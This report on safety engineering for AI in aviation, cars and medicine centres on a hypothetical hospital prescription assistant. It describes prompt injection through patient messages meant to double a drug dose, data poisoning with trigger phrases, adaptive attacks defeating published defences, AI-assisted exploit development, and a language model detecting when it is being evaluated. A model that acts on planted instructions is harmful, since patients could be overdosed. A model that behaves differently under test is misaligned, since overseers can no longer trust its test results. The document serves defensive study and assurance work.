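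The software can itself create hazards. A language model may cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own tool and derived 29 rules for it. Twenty-one of them govern what the model writes, and on 20 adversarial test prompts these raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it. When two newer models analysed the tool's design, they found all eight of the remaining rules, which cover matters such as record-keeping, whereas a weaker pair found three. The poor results of the early studies may therefore understate what current models can do.

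*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) starts from past incidents instead of a diagram. It uses language models to write accident scenarios in the style of NASA's archive of confidential reports from pilots, controllers and other aviation staff. Including a few examples in the prompt improved the validity of the output by about 52%, where a valid scenario had the right format, used permitted values and led to the requested outcome. The researchers judged realism by how closely a scenario resembled a real report that they had held back. This is a sensible check against nonsense, but it favours accidents that resemble past ones, and the hospital assistant has no archive of past accidents to compare with.

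### Gaps in every list

None of these methods can prove that a list of hazards is complete. In STPA, analysts can check every command in the diagram, but not one that they forgot to draw. Suppose a patient's daughter writes the messages on her father's behalf and describes her own symptoms by mistake. If the diagram shows only "patient", nobody will ask what happens when someone else is typing. A diagram also shows the system at one moment, so it can miss gradual changes, such as the clinician in the example reading less and less over several months until they stopped. The ICAO guidance is inconsistent about this. It recommends STPA for complex systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, but lists as a limitation that STPA does not address their dynamic behaviour.

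Likelihoods are mostly guesses. STPA does not produce any, and ICAO notes that some users see this as a drawback, but adds that such figures are often too unreliable to be useful for systems that combine people and technology. Khlaaf calls estimating failure probabilities for AI an open problem and leaves it out of her proposal, yet her example puts the likelihood of a biased output from a language model at between one in 1,000 and one in ten. A hospital with limited money still has to rank its 320 scenarios. It can rank them by severity alone, as Mylius suggests when he recommends starting with the worst losses. It can also measure some of the frequencies itself. If it puts 100 deliberately wrong drafts in the queue and clinicians catch 60, it can estimate that they miss about 40% of errors, which is a much more reliable figure than one in 20.

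The hardest problem is that a general-purpose model has no single use to analyse. The same model may draft prescriptions in one place and write advertisements in another. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general, and concludes that beginning by assessing a model for every conceivable task would be unproductive. In health care, assessing each use separately moves much of the work from the developer to hospitals and their suppliers.

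But neither the hospital nor the developer sees the whole system, so each can draw only part of the diagram. ICAO describes a similar problem at small aviation organisations, which contract out so much work that they cannot see or control key processes. It advises them to do the analysis jointly with other organisations. For the hospital assistant, that would mean the developer, the software supplier and the hospital drawing one diagram together.

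## Attacks on AI models as causes of harm

An attacker could get the hospital assistant to write a wrong prescription by putting instructions in a patient message, without breaking into the hospital's computers. Khlaaf treats a security threat as one type of hazard, so such a message belongs in the same analysis as a missing dose change. The places she recommends checking for hazards include the training data, the input, the trained model and the software around it, and attackers can interfere with all four.

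### Four kinds of attack

*Prompt injection* hides instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's software to approve it. In the hospital, hidden text could change a dose and lead the patient to take an overdose. The text could also arrive in a letter from another clinic that the patient forwards in good faith.

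In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants false examples in a model's training data. A model that has learned a false maximum dose may repeat it for any patient. An attacker could also try to make the model fail only when a certain phrase appears, which ordinary testing would probably miss. A poisoned model that reads scans might overlook tumours and delay treatment.

Attackers can also craft an input that a model misreads but a person would read correctly. The projected "ghost" images that fooled cars are an example, and a car that brakes for one on a motorway can cause a fatal collision.

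The last kind of attack is tampering with the model or its supply chain. An attacker might alter the model file, a software library or the hospital's stored instructions, and patients could then receive drugs they are allergic to. A digital signature, like the one that protects an aircraft's navigation data, shows that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, but not that the training data were sound.

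Defences against these attacks have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers regularly break published defences against crafted inputs with variants of known, simple attacks, and that defences against poisoning have fared similarly. Prompt injection requires the least access of the four attacks, since the attacker only has to get the model to read some text.

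### Rating an attack on the hospital assistant

Suppose an estranged relative knows a patient's password for the hospital website. The relative sends a renewal request containing text meant to make the model double the dose of a heart drug. The table shows ratings for this attack on the five factors carmakers use. The second column is for a better-defended assistant that only a more skilled attacker with inside information can fool.

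| Factor | Relative | Skilled attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One evening: 0 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | **11** |

The rating does account for access. The website is always open, but the attacker needs a patient's account, so the window of opportunity is rated "easy" rather than "unlimited". If the assistant read only notes written by staff on the hospital's own network, the window might be rated "difficult", which scores 10. The skilled attacker's total would then be 20, and the feasibility would drop to "low".

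However, any total up to 13 counts as high feasibility, so both attacks in the table get the same rating. The hospital could spend a lot of money moving from the first column to the second without changing that rating. If only an expert could fool the assistant, and only after a month's work, the attack would score 14, just enough for medium feasibility. Once the expert published the wording, anyone with a patient's account could copy it, and the total would fall back to 1. Attacks written in ordinary language need little equipment or training, so most of them rate as high feasibility.

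The scale also treats a method as either working or not, but a language model may ignore a message nine times and follow it the tenth. VentureBeat reports test results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, when it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 98% after 20. Some situations are evidently much harder to attack than others, so the risk from repeated attempts can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate. None of the scale's five factors covers the number of attempts or the chance that hospital staff would notice a patient sending 200 strange messages.

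When attack feasibility is almost always high, the risk value depends on the severity of the harm, which depends on what the deployer lets the system do. If the assistant can only draft renewals, the relative's message endangers one patient. If it can also open other patients' records and send email, the same weakness could expose thousands of people's medical histories.

### How this differs from an ordinary software flaw

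Often no patch removes the weakness that an attack on an AI model exploits. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by marking part of a query as data, which the database then never runs as a command. A language model has no such boundary. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether it came from the hospital or from a stranger. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in outside text, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is.

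A single weakness can also affect every product built on the same model. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every AI agent that summarises it. Third-party components in medical devices create a similar problem, but a hospital can search a list of components for the faulty version. Weaknesses in models are harder to trace because they can persist from one version to the next. Anthropic found that attacks developed against one of its older models still worked on newer ones when extra safeguards were off. Some attacks also work on other companies' models.

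The third difference is that the model can do the same harm when nobody is attacking it. A patient might paste an old letter into a message to explain why they take a drug. If the letter says "increase to 10 mg" and the model treats this as a current instruction, the draft is as wrong as if the relative had written it. Carmakers can address programming errors under one standard and intruders under another, but here the same weakness allows both the accidental error and the deliberate one. An investigator who sees only the draft may be unable to tell whether there was an attack.

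### How well the defences hold

Test results depend heavily on whether the attacker can adapt. In a fixed test, researchers replay a list of known attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker sees how the system responds and tries again. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection or *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

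One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model following that request. Fixed attacks beat such prompting defences as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time. The gap is smaller in some studies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small open model and used the results of the most successful attack on each. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

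Newer models do very well on fixed tests. The security company Gray Swan built one from attacks submitted to public competitions. On the version that Anthropic reports, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, an attacker with 15 tries against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 1.0% of the time. Gray Swan's partners on the test included the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. Staff from both government bodies also co-wrote the account of the competition by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). NIST has thus helped to measure how vulnerable models are to attack, but a hospital can't determine from a success rate on a shared test what rate it can accept.

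Anthropic also reports a much harder test, in which Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding tasks and succeeded at least once in 38 of them. An extra safeguard that inspects incoming content for planted instructions reduced the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 tasks. The safeguard would help a hospital that noticed the first few failed attacks and blocked the sender, but it would do little against someone who could keep trying unnoticed.

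Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, because the attacker had practised on the same 40 tasks and real attackers rarely can. All the successful attacks went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives hacking-related requests that a filter flags as possibly dangerous. The filter redirected about 64% of requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A filter meant to reduce one risk had therefore increased another, which is the kind of side effect that device makers have to check for under ISO 14971.

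Google DeepMind tested seven models in November 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which 16 cooperating AI agents acted as the attacker, with up to 320 tries per scenario. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session, and text planted in the confirmation is meant to make the model enter particular blood pressure and heart rate readings in a health record. The attack counted as successful only if the model entered almost exactly those values.

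The strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 66 of the 100 scenarios. The other six models each resisted in between one and ten scenarios. The researchers had switched off Google's external defences for the Gemini models, so these results are for the models alone. The planted actions were deliberately harmless, so a model could not resist just by recognising danger. This makes the test a good match for the hospital assistant, since changing "5 mg" to "10 mg" looks like routine work.

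The result also depended on the attacking model. With 150 tries, three weaker Gemini models never defeated Gemini 4 Argon, but a swarm running on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios. A hospital that had tested its assistant only against last year's attackers would have seen no successful attacks.

How well an AI model resists an attack can depend on the attack's route. According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat, but on an average of 3.77% when the instructions were hidden in content it processed as an agent. The second figure is more relevant to the hospital assistant, which works on records and messages from outside.

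### Limiting what the system can do

Even if nobody can stop the model from obeying a planted instruction, the deployer can limit the consequences. David C recommends restricting the system's actions with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. He cites the rule that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person has. He suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

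A patient may ask for a renewal but may not change a dose, so the hospital assistant should not be able to change one while handling a patient's message. An ordinary program could compare each draft with the medication list and block it if the drug, dose or quantity differs. The relative's message could then, at worst, lead to a renewal of the current prescription. The same check would catch the model's mistake with the old letter, which did not involve an attack. Legitimate dose changes would have to go to a clinician without a draft, so the assistant would be less convenient for the hospital. The check also fails if the medication list is wrong, and it would allow a listed dose that the patient's kidneys no longer tolerate.

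There is some encouraging evidence that limits outside the model work, but not much. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only one defence held, in which ordinary program code checked the model's replies, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, most harmful outputs are harder to define than a known secret, which a program can easily search for.

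*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces limits from outside the model. Adaptive attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, and standard ones 4.2%. An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is probably not strong, and the paper warns that the low figure may reflect this as much as the strength of the defence. Anthropic combined its content inspection with a check that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 web-browsing scenarios. Those attacks had been developed against an older model, so the test was closer to one using fixed attacks than adaptive ones.

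The software developer Willison (2026) advises against using a language model where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, even after 6,000 attempts failed in a test. Those attempts were not a random sample of all future attacks, because the next attacker may know a method that nobody in the test had thought of. With a random sample, 6,000 failures would mean that the true success rate was very likely below 1 in 2,000, but this test doesn't support that conclusion.

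### When attackers use AI

AI also helps people attack ordinary software, including the software in aircraft, cars and medical devices. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that a programme called Project Glasswing limited access to a few major technology companies.

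Some security experts thought the alarm was excessive. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the industry's reaction was measured a month after the announcement. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) stressed that the results may depend on how well people direct the models and check their findings.

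The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It separated finding a flaw from developing an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 average, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the rise may reflect more intensive searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library in which earlier AI tools had apparently already found most of the flaws.

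For feasibility ratings, exploit development matters more, because elapsed time and expertise are two of the five factors. The expert who spent five months on the remote braking attack scored 27 points, or very low feasibility. Suppose an AI model lets a merely proficient person do the same work in a month with the same equipment. The new total is

4 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 11,

which is high. Publishing the method has the same effect, but here nobody has published anything or even looked at that car. Every rating that relied on the attacker's need for time and skill becomes doubtful at once, including those for aircraft and medical devices.

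Nobody knows how quickly the ratings will go out of date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace. Over two years, capabilities would grow eightfold at the first rate and more than thirtyfold at the second. AISI could not yet say whether the latest results were a new trend or a single jump.

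Restricting one model delays misuse only for a limited time. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer confine these capabilities to well-meaning users. Anthropic now offers the public a successor with safeguards against misuse, and approved organisations can apply for a version for security work (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

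Epoch AI concludes that if such capabilities became widely available, companies would have to patch vulnerabilities much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The patch for the Contec patient monitors took months, and owners of the Bombardier jets had even longer to fit the locks.

Security ratings based on the access an attack requires should stay valid longer than ratings based on the skill it requires. The attack on Abbott's pacemakers required both skill and closeness to the patient. AI may since have made the skill easier to obtain, but the attacker still has to get close. Similarly, the lock on a jet's network port protects it about as well as it did before Mythos Preview. But a rating that assumes an attack takes five months of expert work needs a deadline for reassessment.

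## Evidence of safety before release

Before an airliner carries passengers, the maker of its software must be able to show the regulator why every line of code is there. Nobody can do this for a trained model, because its behaviour comes from data rather than from code someone wrote. Regulators and standards bodies are still working out what evidence to ask for instead.

### How regulators check ordinary software

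Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, starts from written requirements, for example that a warning must sound if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Engineers break this down into more detailed requirements, write code for each one, and keep records that link every piece of code to a requirement and to the tests that check it. Engineers can use these records to find requirements that have no code, and code that may do something nobody asked for because it has no requirement.

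Reviewers read the requirements, the design and the code. Testers then measure how much of the code their tests run. As with integrity levels in cars, the rigour depends on the worst failure the software could cause. At level C, for "major" failures, the tests must run every statement. At level B, for "hazardous" failures, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, for "catastrophic" failures, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For the landing gear warning, they would change only the height, then only the gear position, and check that the warning switches on or off each time.

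This evidence shows that people specified, wrote and checked the software carefully. Regulators accept it as grounds for trusting the software, even though it doesn't measure how often the software fails.

A neural network can pass the coverage tests very easily. Its program repeats the same few arithmetic steps for every input, so a handful of tests could run every statement. The network's behaviour comes from the numbers that training produced, often billions of them, and no individual number can be traced to a requirement.

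In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that requirements may not fully describe such a system. The older methods still apply to the ordinary software around the model, and they have worked for a few undemanding models. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite projects that reached level C, including a model that reads runway signs, but consider the standard methods insufficient above that level.

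### Operating limits

A statement of the system's operating limits can substitute for detailed requirements. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest concept paper, explains that EASA treats these limits as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace an output to a written rule, but they can show that it occurred in conditions the maker had declared.

Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of hands-off driving limited to divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. The hospital assistant might be limited to adult patients, 40 common drugs, messages in English and renewals at an unchanged dose.

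Limits are only useful if there is a way to detect when the system is outside them. An ordinary program can check the patient's age and whether the drug is on the list, but it can't detect that a daughter is typing for her father, or that a request for more tablets also mentions a worrying new symptom. Cars have the same difficulty when the perception software itself determines whether the road is suitable. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore want several different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is within its limits.

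*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the limits, and proposes a tabular format. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the literature has no comprehensive process for showing that data are both complete and representative. Complete data may not be representative. For example, a set of 3,000 patient messages could mention all 40 drugs but include far too few patients over 80.

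### EASA's learning assurance

EASA calls its main substitute *learning assurance*. Its March 2024 concept paper defines this as planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements, work on data it was not trained on and withstand disturbances.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For a camera system that finds runways, the team would first decide what conditions the images need to show, such as rain, low sun and worn markings. The team would then collect and label the images, train the model, and test it on separate images. Finally, they would build the model into the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.

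In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in notice NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations would have to define each system's operating domain and show that the training, validation and test data represent it. The model could not keep learning in service. Developers would retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a documented change, so that the model in the aircraft remains the one they tested.

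EASA also limits how much can depend on a model, because learning assurance can't yet support the strongest safety claims. Under the 2024 paper, EASA would initially accept no models at assurance levels A or B, since nobody yet had a way to meet some of the hardest objectives. Models trained on unlabelled data could go no higher than level D.

EASA (2026) released a further draft of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds systems that learn by trial and error, and automation with no person present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it also admits large language models under strict limits, and includes two ideas that could change what counts as evidence:

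- *Net safety benefit* would let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where its failure would be catastrophic. Aviation would then have something like the medical device makers' weighing of risk against benefit.
- In *shadow operations*, a system runs alongside the real operation to gather data. The hospital could do this by letting the assistant draft renewals that nobody uses, while clinicians write their own, and comparing the two.

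The concept paper is not binding, and the 2025 notice is still a proposal. A second notice is due to connect the proposal to existing aviation rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 EASA was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

### Standards for cars and machinery

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as an addition to the existing car standards, for safety-critical components whose risks come from a model's behaviour. The developer derives the model's safety requirements from the vehicle's hazards, manages the data sets as carefully as the software, and sets out an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

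ISO 21448 lets the manufacturer choose among several principles for deciding how much risk is acceptable. One is that the new system must be at least as good as whatever it replaces, and another is that its benefits must outweigh any new risks. For example, an automatic braking system might prevent many collisions but sometimes brake for a shadow, which human drivers hardly ever do. This system could meet the second principle but fail the first if engineers applied the first to needless braking alone. The manufacturer then turns the chosen principle into a measurable target for each type of driving situation.

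ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions more generally, including industrial machinery. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that engineers can develop under existing safety standards, technology that also needs other known methods, and technology for which no known methods are sufficient. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might belong to the first class, and a large language model would presumably belong to the third for most safety functions. The report also describes ways to build other components around a model so that safety doesn't depend on the model alone.

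### How much testing would be enough

If nobody can explain why a model is reliable, testers can try to measure its reliability directly. Suppose the system fails with the same probability *p* on every use. The chance that it gets through *n* independent uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5%, because otherwise a system that fails at rate *p* could too easily pass by luck:

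(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

To show that fewer than one draft in 1,000 is wrong, the hospital needs to check about 3,000 drafts and find no errors. At a minute per draft, this would take a pharmacist 50 hours. To show that fewer than one in 100,000 is wrong, it needs to check 300,000 drafts, which would take 5,000 hours, or almost three years' work for one person. If a single error turns up, the hospital needs about 474,000 drafts in total.

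Showing by testing that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. Testing alone can therefore support a modest claim about the hospital assistant, but not the far stronger claim that aviation needs.

These figures also assume that the system stays the same throughout testing, that the checker recognises every failure, and that the trials are independent. If the pharmacist overlooks one error in ten, the number of drafts needed rises from 300,000 to about 333,000. Rewording each of 1,000 messages 300 times produces 300,000 tests, but testers may learn little more from them than from the original 1,000.

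The most important assumption is that test use resembles real use. If no test message contains the obsolete brand name that the model misreads, 300,000 correct drafts are weak evidence about a clinic where one message in 50 contains it. The failure rate there could be 2%, 2,000 times the limit the test seemed to establish.

A system can also have a low average failure rate but fail dangerously often for some combinations of drug and patient. Forty drugs, five age groups and four levels of kidney function make 800 combinations. If testers spread 300,000 drafts evenly across them, each combination gets 375. Even if all 375 are correct, they show only that the failure rate for that combination is below one in 125.

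NASA's software handbook says teams should set success criteria and probabilistic thresholds before deploying an AI system. A team that picks its threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that the system meets. The handbook also calls for people to judge ambiguous cases. For the hospital, these would include drafts that two pharmacists assess differently.

### Why benchmarks are weak evidence

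Most published evidence about the safety of AI models comes from *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% test only for risks that their designers already knew about, and only two test for wholly unforeseen risks. About 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, so a rude reply can count as much as one that recommends a fatal dose. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those include a principled justification for the levels.

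A benchmark also has its own mix of questions, which is seldom the mix that users ask. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In one benchmark, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Self-harm made up 0.05% of a sample of real conversations and sexual content 5.93%. The formula gives

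(1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 ≈ 0.000011 for self-harm, and

(1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0090 for sexual content.

The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the second kind of failure would be about 800 times as common. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content than its own formula produces.) Frequency alone doesn't measure harm, since one bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than hundreds of the other kind.

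A model may also score high because the test questions were in its training data. Benchmarks usually test the model alone, so they can't show which errors a clinician with 40 drafts to review will overlook. They are more useful for finding problems than for showing that a model is safe. If the assistant's model confuses two drugs on a public test, the hospital learns something important, but it would learn much less from a perfect score.

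### Models that recognise tests

A test is only informative if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and turn up the pollution controls until the test ended. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which covers the model's tests and risks, describes increased signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

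A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would in use, but more tests of the same kind can't confirm this. If the model is more careful when it detects a test, 300,000 correct drafts establish its failure rate under test but leave its failure rate in use unknown. A certificate based on those drafts would be valid only for the model's behaviour in tests it can detect.

Realistic tests reduce the problem. Invented patients with round-number ages and no medical history could easily reveal to a model that it is being tested. Shadow operations avoid most such clues because the model receives real requests in their usual form. Researchers exposed the Volkswagen cars in a similar way, by measuring their emissions on ordinary roads. But rare emergencies take a long time to appear in shadow operations, so testers still have to stage them.

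### Components that limit the model

Engineers don't have to rely on a model's test results if a simpler component that they can check fully prevents the model from doing anything dangerous. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes how the German research institute tried this for the technology company Hitachi, along the lines of TR 5469. A simulated robot arm had to move a workpiece while a person entered its work area in various ways. The arm had learned to plan its movements by trial and error, which guarantees nothing about the result, so the engineers added protective and monitoring measures that could intervene.

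In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the share that ended safely, and all the measures together did better than any one alone. The arm also became overcautious, and the protection sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished the job safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable.

If a robot arm passed all 10,000 simulated scenarios, that would show only that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 for people who move like the simulated ones. A good limit on the arm's movement can provide stronger evidence. If a separate sensor cuts the power whenever someone comes within a metre, engineers can calculate how far the arm travels before it stops, whatever movement the planner had commanded.

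Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use a different method for collision avoidance. A table already lists the correct advice for pilots for every combination of distance, angle and other factors. Even a heavily reduced version takes up more than two gigabytes, but a current flight computer may have only half a gigabyte of memory. The researchers trained a small neural network to reproduce the table, then compared the two at every entry. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of entries. They stored the correct answers for the rest in a second, small table, which the system checks before it uses the network.

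The combined system gives the correct answer for every entry in the table, and for horizontal manoeuvres it needs almost a thousandth of the space. The guarantee covers only the points in the table, but real aircraft also fly between them. The tables used were also simplified, and the full ones are up to 10,000 times larger. The bigger limitation is that the method needs a complete set of correct answers. If one exists, a larger second table can make even a poor network safe.

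A system that reaches a limit also needs a safe state to fall back on. A robot arm can stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't, so its fallback must be another way of flying. The hospital assistant can pass a doubtful request to a clinician, which is safe as long as the clinician answers before the patient runs out of medicine.

Nobody has a simple way to check open-ended advice. Suppose the hospital lets the assistant answer patients' questions, and one patient asks whether chest pain can wait until Monday. A program could look up whether two named drugs interact, but to judge that answer it would need about as much medical knowledge as the assistant. A second language model could review the answer and would probably catch some mistakes, but it may share the first model's blind spots and is just as hard to verify. Aviation has an easier task here. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*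 (Waller) lists mostly narrow uses, such as spotting debris on a runway.

### A safety case for the hospital assistant

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Some AI developers now publish similar documents, such as the Anthropic risk report that the evaluation group METR reviewed in October 2026.

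The hospital's main claim might be that the assistant is acceptably safe for drafting unchanged prescription renewals for adults, covering 40 drugs, if a clinician approves every draft. A small safety case could support this claim with five narrower ones. The results in this example are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| No draft changes the drug, dose or quantity | Review and tests of the program that compares drafts with the medication list | The list is out of date |
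| Staff see every request that gets no draft within a day | Tests of the program that forwards these requests | The patient has already run out |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts are wrong in any other way | 3,000 correct drafts from shadow operations | Patients write about different things in winter |
| Clinicians catch at least half of the wrong drafts | They caught 60 of 100 planted ones | They read more carefully during the trial |
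| The model in use is the one the hospital tested | The supplier's contract; an automatic version check | The developer withdraws that version |

The argument must then explain why these claims are enough. If one draft in 1,000 is wrong, the clinician misses half of those and the pharmacist misses one in ten, the chance of a wrong prescription is

1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20,000,

or about five a year in 100,000 renewals. Writing this down reveals a gap, because the table contains no evidence about the pharmacist. The hospital must also decide whether five is acceptable. It could compare that number with the errors that clinicians made before, if anyone counted them. Lee and colleagues point out that AI systems often have to be judged against people or older systems that nobody ever certified.

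People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The last column of the table partly counters this bias, particularly if someone with no stake in the project fills it in and tries to prove each claim wrong.

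The last row is often outside the hospital's control because, as Lee and colleagues note, many AI applications depend on models that another company can update without notice. The first two claims would still hold with a new model, because they rest on ordinary programs. The hospital would have to collect another 3,000 drafts for the third claim. It would also have to repeat the trial with planted errors if the new model's mistakes were harder to spot.

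## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing systems in service

The hospital's safety case holds only while the patients, the staff and the model stay roughly as they were during testing. All three will change, so someone has to keep checking the safety case after release. Aviation, carmaking and medicine have established ways to do this, but they rely on signs of trouble that a language model often doesn't produce.

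### What each industry watches

Airlines routinely copy data from an aircraft's recorders after ordinary flights. A program searches the data for events such as a landing approach that was too fast or too steep. International rules require this monitoring for aeroplanes heavier than 27 tonnes. Steep approaches are far more common than crashes, and almost all of them end in a safe landing. An airline that finds too many steep approaches at one airport can change its procedures before anyone gets hurt.

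Carmakers have traditionally relied on warranty claims, dealers' repair records and owners' complaints to find defects, and connected cars now send back data as well. UN Regulation 155 also requires carmakers to monitor their vehicles for cyberattacks.

The European Union requires manufacturers to have a surveillance plan for each medical device. They collect complaints, examine returned devices and read published studies, and makers of higher-risk devices must update their safety report at least once a year. Complaints are a weak measure because many people never report a problem. A registry of everyone with a particular implant is better because it also counts the patients who had no problems.

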